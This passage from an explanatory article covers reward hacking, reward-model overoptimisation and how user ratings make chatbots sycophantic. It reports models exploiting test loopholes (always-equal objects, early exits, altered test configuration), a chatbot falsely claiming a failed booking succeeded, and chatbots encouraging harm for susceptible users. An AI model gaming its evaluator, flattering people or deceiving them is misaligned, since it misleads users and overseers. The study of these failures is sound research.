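| 1,000 | 8.01 | 2.29 | 63.2% | −2.32 |

The curve rises and then falls because the two effects grow at different speeds. Going from 10 answers to 100 improves the best ordinary answer by 0.69, but going from 100 to 1,000 improves it by only 0.52. Between 10 answers and 1,000, the chance of an exploit rises from 1 per cent to 63 per cent. The best choice is about 40 answers, with an expected value of 1.27. A developer who looked only at the scores would see them keep improving, from 2.25 to 8.01. Checking answers by hand might not reveal the problem, since a random sample of 200 would contain no exploit about four times out of five.

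Whether the true reward rises before it falls depends on how rare the exploit is. If one answer in ten were an exploit, choosing the higher-scoring of two answers would already be worse than taking the first (−0.63 against −0.50). Wahi makes the same point with five possible outputs and two faulty scorers. The first scorer overrates two outputs that the model rarely produces. As the number of samples grows, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10. The second scorer makes its largest error on the output that the model produces half the time, and the true reward falls from the start.

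Optimising an imperfect score can go wrong even without a separate population of exploits. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses scores made up of true value plus error and finds that the outcome depends on how the errors are distributed. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law. If very large errors are more common than very large true values, a strong form can appear, in which higher scores go with lower true values among the top-scoring items. This happens because the very highest scores are almost entirely error, while slightly lower ones still required some true value.

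### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model's scores for the language model's replies changed.

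They applied pressure in two ways. Best-of-n sampling works like the example above, with n replies from which the proxy picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. They measured how far each had moved the model by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 for 10 replies and 5.9 for 1,000. The gold scores fitted two curves:

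best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β·ln d)

α describes the early benefit of optimisation, and β describes the damage that builds up later. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold score of 1 when d is 2, and reaching that peak takes about 150 replies. When d reaches 4, the whole gain is gone. The reinforcement-learning curve also rises and falls, but its formula can't be right very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope.

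Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it predicted the results well when they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the gold score fell. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 they did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise.

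Noise alone can't explain these curves. When true values and errors are normally distributed, as in the ordinary answers above, the true value always rises with the score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the shortfall in the early gains to regressional Goodhart and most of the later fall to extremal Goodhart. They didn't expect adversarial Goodhart because their models weren't capable enough for it, and they warned that the curves might no longer hold once models were.

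A more basic limit is that the gold model defined the truth, so the experiment measured only the gap between the proxy and the gold model's labels. It left out the gap between labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

### What later experiments changed

Methods that skip the reward model can also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of replies changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it didn't remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

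Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

The reasoning is similar to the example of picking the best answer. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, so the most a developer can learn from them is which of those replies is best. The best of many normal draws grows very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. The KL limit imposes a similar ceiling. If the replies' true values have a standard deviation of σ, the gain can't exceed σ√(2K). For example, using a perfect score to pick the best of 1,000 replies gives a K of 5.9, which limits the gain to 3.44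 standard deviations. The actual gain would be 3.24.

This means there is no single safe amount of optimisation. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in step with log M. If K is smaller, the developer leaves some of the information in the data unused, and if it is larger, training starts to fit the proxy's errors. Collecting more data raises the limit only slowly. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the gain by only about 40 per cent.

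Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had, and with proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy they found the number of replies, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M and 80.3 per cent for the square root of M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than their own formula did. The experiments therefore show clearly that returns diminish steeply, but they are weaker evidence for the square root in the formula. The theorem guarantees that a well-chosen set of comparisons can bring the gain within a constant factor of the ceiling, but it doesn't predict how fast quality falls once optimisation has gone too far.

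### When is a proxy safe at any pressure?

A developer might hope for a proxy that is safe however hard the training pushes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define exactly what that would take. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns from the proxy and J₂(π) its average total true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

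J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ looks like progress but makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth 2 together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It may give two outcomes the same score when one is better, but it never scores the worse one higher.

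The second proxy fails if the robot can act at random. For example, one policy might clean only the attic, on 60 per cent of days, while another cleans the attic on 50 per cent of days and the kitchen every day. The proxy gives the first policy 0.6 and the second 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two rewards weight these frequencies differently, some small change in them raises one sum and lowers the other. So when a policy can change slightly in any direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or in trivial cases such as a reward that never varies. This still holds when considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. Useful unhackable proxies always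 exist for a finite list of policies, but a chatbot's policy is a set of probabilities that training can adjust continuously.

Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition is stricter than most developers need. It counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the policies it misranks, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. They give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The proxy would fail to reward this, but nobody needs to worry about it because training would not produce such a robot.

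*Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires only that the proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations a base policy encounters. Under its definition, as described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), hacking occurs if the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is closer to what a developer fears, but a good correlation gives little protection against hacking. In the example with exploits, scores and true values have a correlation of 0.65 before any selection, yet the top-scoring answer of 1,000 is much worse than one picked at random.

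### Effort moves to what earns a reward

Economists have an explanation of why proxies fail that doesn't depend on noise or strange exploits. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a worker whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure well. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. A teacher has limited time, so a stronger incentive to raise scores leads to more test practice and less time spent on curiosity or clear speech.

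Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, such as computation, to divide among several qualities of its output. Each quality has a true weight w. The evaluation gives measured qualities a reward weight r and ignores the others. The agent behaves as if its weights were

measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

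unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour in place of the designers' real aims. Wang and Huang prove that if λ is above zero and some quality goes unmeasured, the agent divides its effort wrongly, and unmeasured qualities never get more than their proper share. They conclude that reward hacking is inevitable and no bug fix will end it.

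The loss from optimising an imperfect score is inevitable, but it isn't necessarily large. Suppose a chatbot's replies have two equally important qualities, a pleasant tone, which the evaluation measures, and factual accuracy, which it doesn't. Let w and r both be 1, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. An equal split of effort is then best. With λ at 0.5, the chatbot spends 80 per cent of its effort on tone, and the total value of the reply is only 5 per cent lower than with an equal split. With λ at 0.9, it spends 99 per cent on tone, and the loss is 23 per cent.

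One objection to the claim, found in Wahi's survey of optimisation methods, is that a single number can rank the outcomes of a task perfectly. Wang and Huang anticipate a similar objection and argue that one overall score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, leaving nearly all the dimensions of quality uncontrolled. But a single score could be the sum of all the qualities, each correctly weighted, and an agent that maximised it would divide its effort perfectly. The proof rules this case out by assuming that the evaluation omits some qualities completely, but an evaluation that produces one number need not omit any. A perfect single score is also the exception that Skalse and colleagues' theorem allows.

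The objection refutes the claim of inevitability, but it is little help to developers because nobody knows the correct weights for a conversation. Wang and Huang's result is better read as a conditional claim that effort will drift away from anything that matters but has no effect on the score. They also propose predicting the drift before release by computing how strongly a reward model responds to each quality and comparing this with the quality's true weight. If a reward model overvalues user satisfaction relative to accuracy, developers could expect sycophancy. This comparison also requires the true weights, which would have to come from experts or user studies.

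Wang and Huang's second result concerns agents that use tools. Each tool needs checking, and so does each pair of tools that can interact. If every pair interacts, ten tools require 55 checks and 100 tools require 5,050. A team that can run five checks per tool covers 91 per cent of what needs checking with ten tools, but only 10 per cent with 100. This assumes that all interactions matter equally, which seems unlikely, and Wang and Huang present no experiments. Their prediction that giving the same model more tools should make its unmeasured qualities worse can be tested, however.

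### Do models learn what the evaluator checks?

In all these accounts, the optimiser can work without any information about exploits, as the program that picks the top-scoring answer does. A capable language model might also learn how its evaluator works and use that knowledge on purpose.

This possibility is part of the proxy compression hypothesis, which Wang and colleagues propose in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They attribute reward hacking to three forces. First, an evaluator compresses many human concerns into a simple score, so very different replies, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake, can earn the same reward. Second, optimisation pushes the model towards whichever reply is easier to produce. Third, the model and the evaluator adapt to each other as developers repair the evaluator and retrain the model, and the two may end up sharing blind spots. Wang and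 colleagues describe hacking that escalates from exploiting surface features such as length, to faking reasoning and manipulating the evaluator, to tampering with tests. The hypothesis organises many findings, but compression alone doesn't prove that hacking must occur, as the perfect single score shows.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for knowledge of the evaluator in a model during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open coding model, on programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests. The tests had three loopholes. A program could return an object that Python treats as equal to anything, exit before a test could fail, or add a file that changes how the tests run. The researchers measured real success with a complete set of tests that did not affect the reward.

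In the familiar pattern, the pass rate on the rewarded tests climbed to 86 per cent, while the real pass rate peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent.

At each stage, Beigi and colleagues also showed the model fixed pieces of code and asked whether each solved the problem, whether it would pass the tests, and how it might pass without solving the problem. Two other models graded the replies. The model's ability to judge correctness passed a set threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict test results at step 47, and its ability to explain a loophole at step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least a quarter of solutions in two consecutive evaluations, began at step 164.

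These answers helped predict the model's later behaviour. Among versions hacking less than 5 per cent of the time, those with the lowest scores on the questions had a hacking rate of 5 per cent after 20 more steps, while those with the highest scores reached 37 per cent. A developer who measured only current behaviour would have seen little difference between the two groups.

Closing loopholes changed the model's behaviour more than its knowledge of them. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes partway through training, the model moved to the third, which then accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of its hacks. When they switched to the complete tests, hacking fell from 40 per cent to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent, but the model could still explain the loopholes almost as well as before. After 80 steps they brought back the faulty tests, and sustained hacking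 returned in 22 steps instead of 164.

Still, knowledge of the evaluator may not be what starts the hacking. In one example from the same experiment, the model used the always-equal object at step 40 and apparently believed that this solved the problem. By step 140, it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. Some hacks therefore came before the model could explain them, and reward may have taught it the trick first and the explanation later. However, the model could explain the hacking when asked before sustained hacking began.

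Beigi and colleagues found stronger evidence that the knowledge plays a part by removing directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the three abilities. Hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator barely changed, from 61 to 59 per cent. But the removal also reduced honest solutions that passed the faulty tests and only partly passed the complete ones, and ordinary failures increased.

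All of this evidence comes from coding tasks with loopholes that the experimenters already knew about. They had the complete tests, so they could tell a hack from a solution. Chatbot developers have no such tests for advice or conversation, and in those settings the evaluator that a model learns to predict may be the user.

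## How honest user ratings mislead a chatbot

A user who gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up usually means it, but even a sincere rating is only loosely connected with the quality of the reply. A reply earns a thumbs-up if it pleases the user and the user then bothers to react. If displeased users never give one,

P(thumbs-up) = P(the user is pleased) × P(the user reacts, if pleased)

A reply's quality affects the first factor only to the extent that good replies please people, and it may not affect the second at all. Training can raise the result through either factor.

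Suppose a chatbot explains a tax form to 100,000 people and says good night to another 100,000, and 80 per cent of each group is pleased. If one pleased person in 800 gives the tax explanation a thumbs-up and one in 400 gives the good night a thumbs-up, the explanations get 100 thumbs-up and the farewells get 200. A reward model fitted to these ratings will score farewells higher.

Users also rate a reply based on what they know at the time. Someone who gets a clear, confident but wrong explanation of a tax form may rate it highly and learn of the error only when the tax office writes back.

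### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions, which Meta AI users can add by pressing and holding a reply. Only about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages get a heart, mostly in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. Users often add one as a friendly way to end the conversation.

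Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week, which is the difference between a 50 per cent chance and a 52 per cent chance. The link need not be causal, since people who enjoy chatting with a machine may both give more hearts and come back more often.

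Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. They counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, even though 999 replies in 1,000, good and bad, don't get one. The reward model still predicted hearts well. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher 85 per cent of the time. They also used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often real users gave hearts when they tried those versions.

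They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used a helpfulness reward learned from expert annotators' comparisons, with a weight of 0.7, and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3. Only the weight on hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
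|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase is small in absolute terms, about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from below 1 per cent to almost 19 per cent.

Han and colleagues give the loss of helpfulness as 4 per cent for the lower weight and 16 per cent for the higher one, but only the differences between such scores are meaningful. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to that of the version with the higher weight on hearts about 56 times in 100. For the version with a weight of 0.1, the figure is 52.

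The goodbyes were a clear case of reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said goodbye, then said it again each time the user typed more. Both heart-trained versions also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question.

Goodbyes probably explain few of the extra hearts, however. If the additional goodbyes attracted hearts at twice the average rate, they would explain only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Han and colleagues think tone explains most of the increase. The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

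The reward model still predicted hearts after training, but hearts had become a less reliable sign of quality. Its average score rose by 18 per cent for one heart-trained version and 33 per cent for the other, compared with real increases of 9.7 and 28 per cent, so it overestimated the gains but was roughly right. None of the ten versions in the earlier test had trained on hearts, so if one of them got more hearts, users may well have liked it better in general. Once hearts became a goal, training favoured the easiest ways to get them. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, so training with it did little to encourage accuracy.

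Han and colleagues still recommend the reward model for screening new versions before release, together with separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They warn that the reward model alone would mainly measure positive tone.

### Clarifying questions, topics and moods

Nie and colleagues, who work on AI characters at Meta, found similar problems with the thumbs-up. Besides the friendly goodbyes, they found three other biases in their users' ratings.

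When users rate a chatbot, they often ignore an early clarifying question and reward the concrete answer that follows. A chatbot that asks "Which city are you in?" before recommending a restaurant gets no credit for the question, so a model trained on thumbs-up ratings learns to write a long answer covering many cities instead.

The share of positive ratings also depends on the type of conversation. Suppose romantic role-play gets nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, while requests for images get only two. A reward model can then predict many ratings by recognising the type of conversation, without learning what makes one reply better than another.

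Finally, the reward models gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns. If a user was thrilled by the chatbot's third message, a dull fourth message may score well too.

Nie and colleagues also had a failed release, their twelfth version (V12). A reward model trained on conversations with the public rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, whereas successful versions had usually scored between 50 and 65 per cent. A second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, rated V12's replies higher only 43.7 per cent of the time. In a week-long trial with real users, the share of people who engaged hardly changed, and engagement among them fell by 2.9 per cent. V12 also used far too many emojis.

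The team blames V12's failure on overfitting, meaning that training had exploited the reward model's errors on public conversations. They don't say they trained V12 directly on thumbs-up ratings, so its failure is weaker evidence against user ratings than the heart experiment. But because of this failure and the biases, they decided not to use predicted user reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

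They still used two of these predictions in a smaller role, whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation. The chatbot writes several replies to a prompt. Each reply's score comes mostly from a reward model based on trained annotators' preferences, and the predicted reactions add to it. The next version of the chatbot learns to imitate the highest-scoring reply. The two predictions may partly correct each other, since a warm farewell attracts thumbs-up but gives the user no reason to write again.

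### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made the same kind of mistake with a GPT-4o update that it began releasing on 24 April 2025. ChatGPT, which used the model, had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes involving memory, fresher data and feedback, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

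A small change in weight can have this effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 2 on the main reward and 0 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 1 and 3. If the weight on thumbs-up is 0.3, the honest reply wins by 2.0 to 1.9. At a weight of 0.4 it loses by 2.0 to 2.2, although its lead on the main reward is unchanged.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the user trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it probably had the same bias as the new reward, and that bias could explain the good result.

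Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

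By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned to rely more on hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI did not say in either statement that it would stop training on thumbs-up ratings.

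Long-term satisfaction is a better goal but harder to train on. Han and colleagues found that reactions such as hearts are fairly easy to predict from a reply, while outcomes such as whether the user is still around weeks later are much harder. When someone stops using a chatbot, it isn't clear which earlier reply, if any, was the cause.

This explanation comes from OpenAI itself, which called it an early assessment. OpenAI released several changes together, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up ratings.

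### Why people approve of flattery

Controlled experiments give better evidence that users reward sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common sycophancy is. They tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average.

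In one experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of them used a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and the rest used one that didn't. People with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about half a point higher on a seven-point scale, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

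In two other experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute the forum had judged. Those who read a sycophantic reply again rated it higher, and it made them less willing to apologise. Telling people a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it, but the reply changed their view of the dispute just as much.

These participants gave their opinions honestly, and a company that collected their ratings would have learned to side with its users. But the chatbot either approved or disapproved, with no neutral version for comparison, so the ratings may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. Also, nobody established who had been at fault in the live conversations, and all the participants lived in the United States.

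Users can miss sycophancy even when they look for mistakes, because a reply can mislead without containing a false statement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as a bias in what information people see. Suppose a user trying to work out a hidden rule for number sequences guesses "rising even numbers", when the real rule is "rising numbers". If a chatbot offers 2, 4, 6 and then 10, 12, 14, both sequences fit the real rule, but they make the user more certain of the wrong guess. A random sequence such as 3, 8, 11 might have exposed the error. The user would probably still rate the conversation as productive.

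*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found this kind of selection in advice on decisions. The chatbot was 28.7 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration in favour of an option if the participant already leaned towards it. Its first replies agreed with the user in 26 of 30 tasks and disagreed in one.

Even users who get poor results may not blame the chatbot, in which case they wouldn't give it a thumbs-down. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people worked on technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. One participant did worse with the more sycophantic chatbot and blamed this on having asked uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternative ideas because nobody had asked for any.

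### Sycophancy without ratings

User ratings can be blamed too much for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three open model families at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

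One measure was how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The models did this most at the start, when they had only learned to predict text, giving in between 59 and 78 per cent of the time.

Ratings are therefore not the only source of sycophancy, and probably not the main one in these models. The study is weaker evidence about live thumbs-up ratings, because the three families learned from prepared preference data rather than their own users' reactions. Some of the early sycophancy may also come indirectly from ratings, because developers often fine-tune models on replies from existing chatbots, which may have learned to please their raters.

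Nie and colleagues saw something similar with emojis. They removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored the text, so using emojis couldn't raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### Making wrong answers more convincing

A chatbot that learns from approval could also become better at defending its mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long passages. Their model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In one version of the experiment, they trained it using a reward model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. People had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. They accepted 46.7 per cent of its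 wrong answers before the training and 70.2 per cent afterwards, although it hadn't become more accurate. The trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

A similar effect appeared in programming, where training rewarded the model for code that passed two simple tests. After training, people accepted 47.9 per cent of the wrong programs, up from 29.6 per cent. The trained model's code was harder to read, so people relied more on writing their own tests, and some of the faulty programs passed all of them.

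The study attracted a lot of attention, but its design had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the training program had cut each passage from about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the remaining text didn't contain the answer. The reward model was never given the passage. Because the language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise one, training could improve little except the persuasiveness of the arguments.

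When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, used a newer model and let it reason step by step, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. They repeated only the experiment based on Chatbot Arena votes and didn't run a new test with people. The same kind of cut affected about a third of the problems in the programming task. The original team replied that they had deliberately limited the information because real evaluators also lack information, though their paper doesn't mention this.

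The criticism undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF with paid annotators makes models misleading. But the people in the study did accept more wrong answers, so the experiment still shows what can happen when the source of the reward can't check the facts. Chatbot users often can't check them, because people tend to ask about things they don't know. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products.

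### Singling out the users who can be swayed

A chatbot usually has more information about the user it is talking to than about a paid annotator who will judge its reply later. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model might learn as a result. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

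In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and reacted badly when the chatbot admitted it. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot claimed the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but 2 per cent rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage that 2 per cent and kept giving everyone else sound advice.

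Some arithmetic shows why training leads there. Suppose 98 per cent of users give a thumbs-up to sound advice 80 per cent of the time and to encouragement 20 per cent of the time, and the other 2 per cent do the reverse.

| Policy | Average thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 78.8% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 21.2% |
| Encouragement only for the susceptible 2% | 80.0% |

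The targeted policy scores best, but only by 1.2 percentage points, so a developer watching the average might see nothing unusual. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's.

The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but the chatbot then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

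No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble. They admit that one of the four settings was unrealistic. In the therapy setting, the descriptions of susceptible users initially said or implied that they were gullible, but the chatbot still learned to target them without that hint. The experiment shows that a chatbot trained with a standard method can learn such a strategy if some users reward it, but it doesn't measure how many real users would do so.

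### What paid annotators miss

Paid annotators have faults too. They follow guidelines written by researchers, which Han and colleagues argue may not match what ordinary users care about. An annotator comparing two replies to a message about a failing marriage doesn't know the user who wrote it and won't have to live with the advice. The user can at least say whether a reply addressed the problem.

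Simple user reactions also contain more usable information than one might expect. Han and colleagues split an existing set of paired comparisons into single replies marked good or bad, as if each had come from a different conversation. A reward model trained on these replies was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the better reply than one trained on the original pairs.

Conversations can help even without ratings. Nie and colleagues trained the same model on prompts from recent conversations and on prompts from conversations with older versions. The recent prompts led to 10.6 per cent more engagement among active users.

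A user who likes a warm reply may not be making a mistake. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found positive feelings about it in about 10 per cent of them. One user, a mental health professional, defended the chatbot's affirming style. Only about 1.3 per cent of the discussions described a loss of trust, but some of these cases were serious. ChatGPT's praise convinced one person that a project would succeed, and they later regretted believing it.

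Negative reactions may be more informative than positive ones. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In the two days after the GPT-4o release, the company was watching user feedback along with other evidence when it recognised the problem its own tests had missed.

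## How users and competitors abuse ratings on purpose

OpenAI could learn from its users' complaints in April 2025 because most of the complaints were sincere. A thumbs-down from someone who wants to sabotage a chatbot looks the same as a sincere one.

Crowd ratings are easy to abuse. An email address is often enough to open an account, so one person can pose as many. Nobody can prove that a rating is dishonest, because someone who picks the worse of two replies may really prefer it. People can also profit from changing the result. A high rank on Arena is good advertising for a model's maker, and outsiders can bet on the rankings. According to DeFi Rate, a website about prediction markets, bets on Kalshi and Polymarket will settle by Arena's text ranking on 31 December 2026. Anyone holding such a bet has a reason to vote for whichever model helps the bet, even when its reply is worse.

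### What happened to Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenage girl, on Twitter. Within a day Tay was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. People often cite Tay as an example of a chatbot that learned bad behaviour from trolls.

The public record supports only a weaker claim. Users discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they wrote after the words "repeat after me", and many of its worst posts were such echoes, which require no learning. Other offensive posts were not echoes, such as when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist and Tay brought up Hitler. Tay could have picked this up from users that day or from the public data Microsoft had used to build it.

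Two days after the launch, Microsoft vice-president Peter Lee wrote that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, but he didn't say what the vulnerability was. Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, so some learning is plausible. But the company never published an account of how Tay learned or whether its model changed at all during its 16 hours online. The episode is good evidence that people will organise to corrupt a public chatbot, but we can learn little from it about how their messages affect a model in training.

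### Finding trolls by their record

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied that second question in controlled experiments at Meta. They trained a small model to classify messages as safe or unsafe, using labels from simulated users. Half the users were helpers, who labelled every message correctly, and half were trolls. The messages came from real people, some of whom had tried to write unsafe messages that would be hard to recognise, such as insults without rude words. Each experiment used only 200 training messages, about ten per user.

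The standard method treats every label as correct. The best alternative evaluates each user's whole record. It trains a model on part of the data, uses that model to predict the labels on the rest, and counts how often each user disagrees with the predictions. It drops users who disagree too often, then any suspicious labels from the users who remain.

| Type of troll | Error with standard training | Error when judging the user's record |
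|---|---|---|
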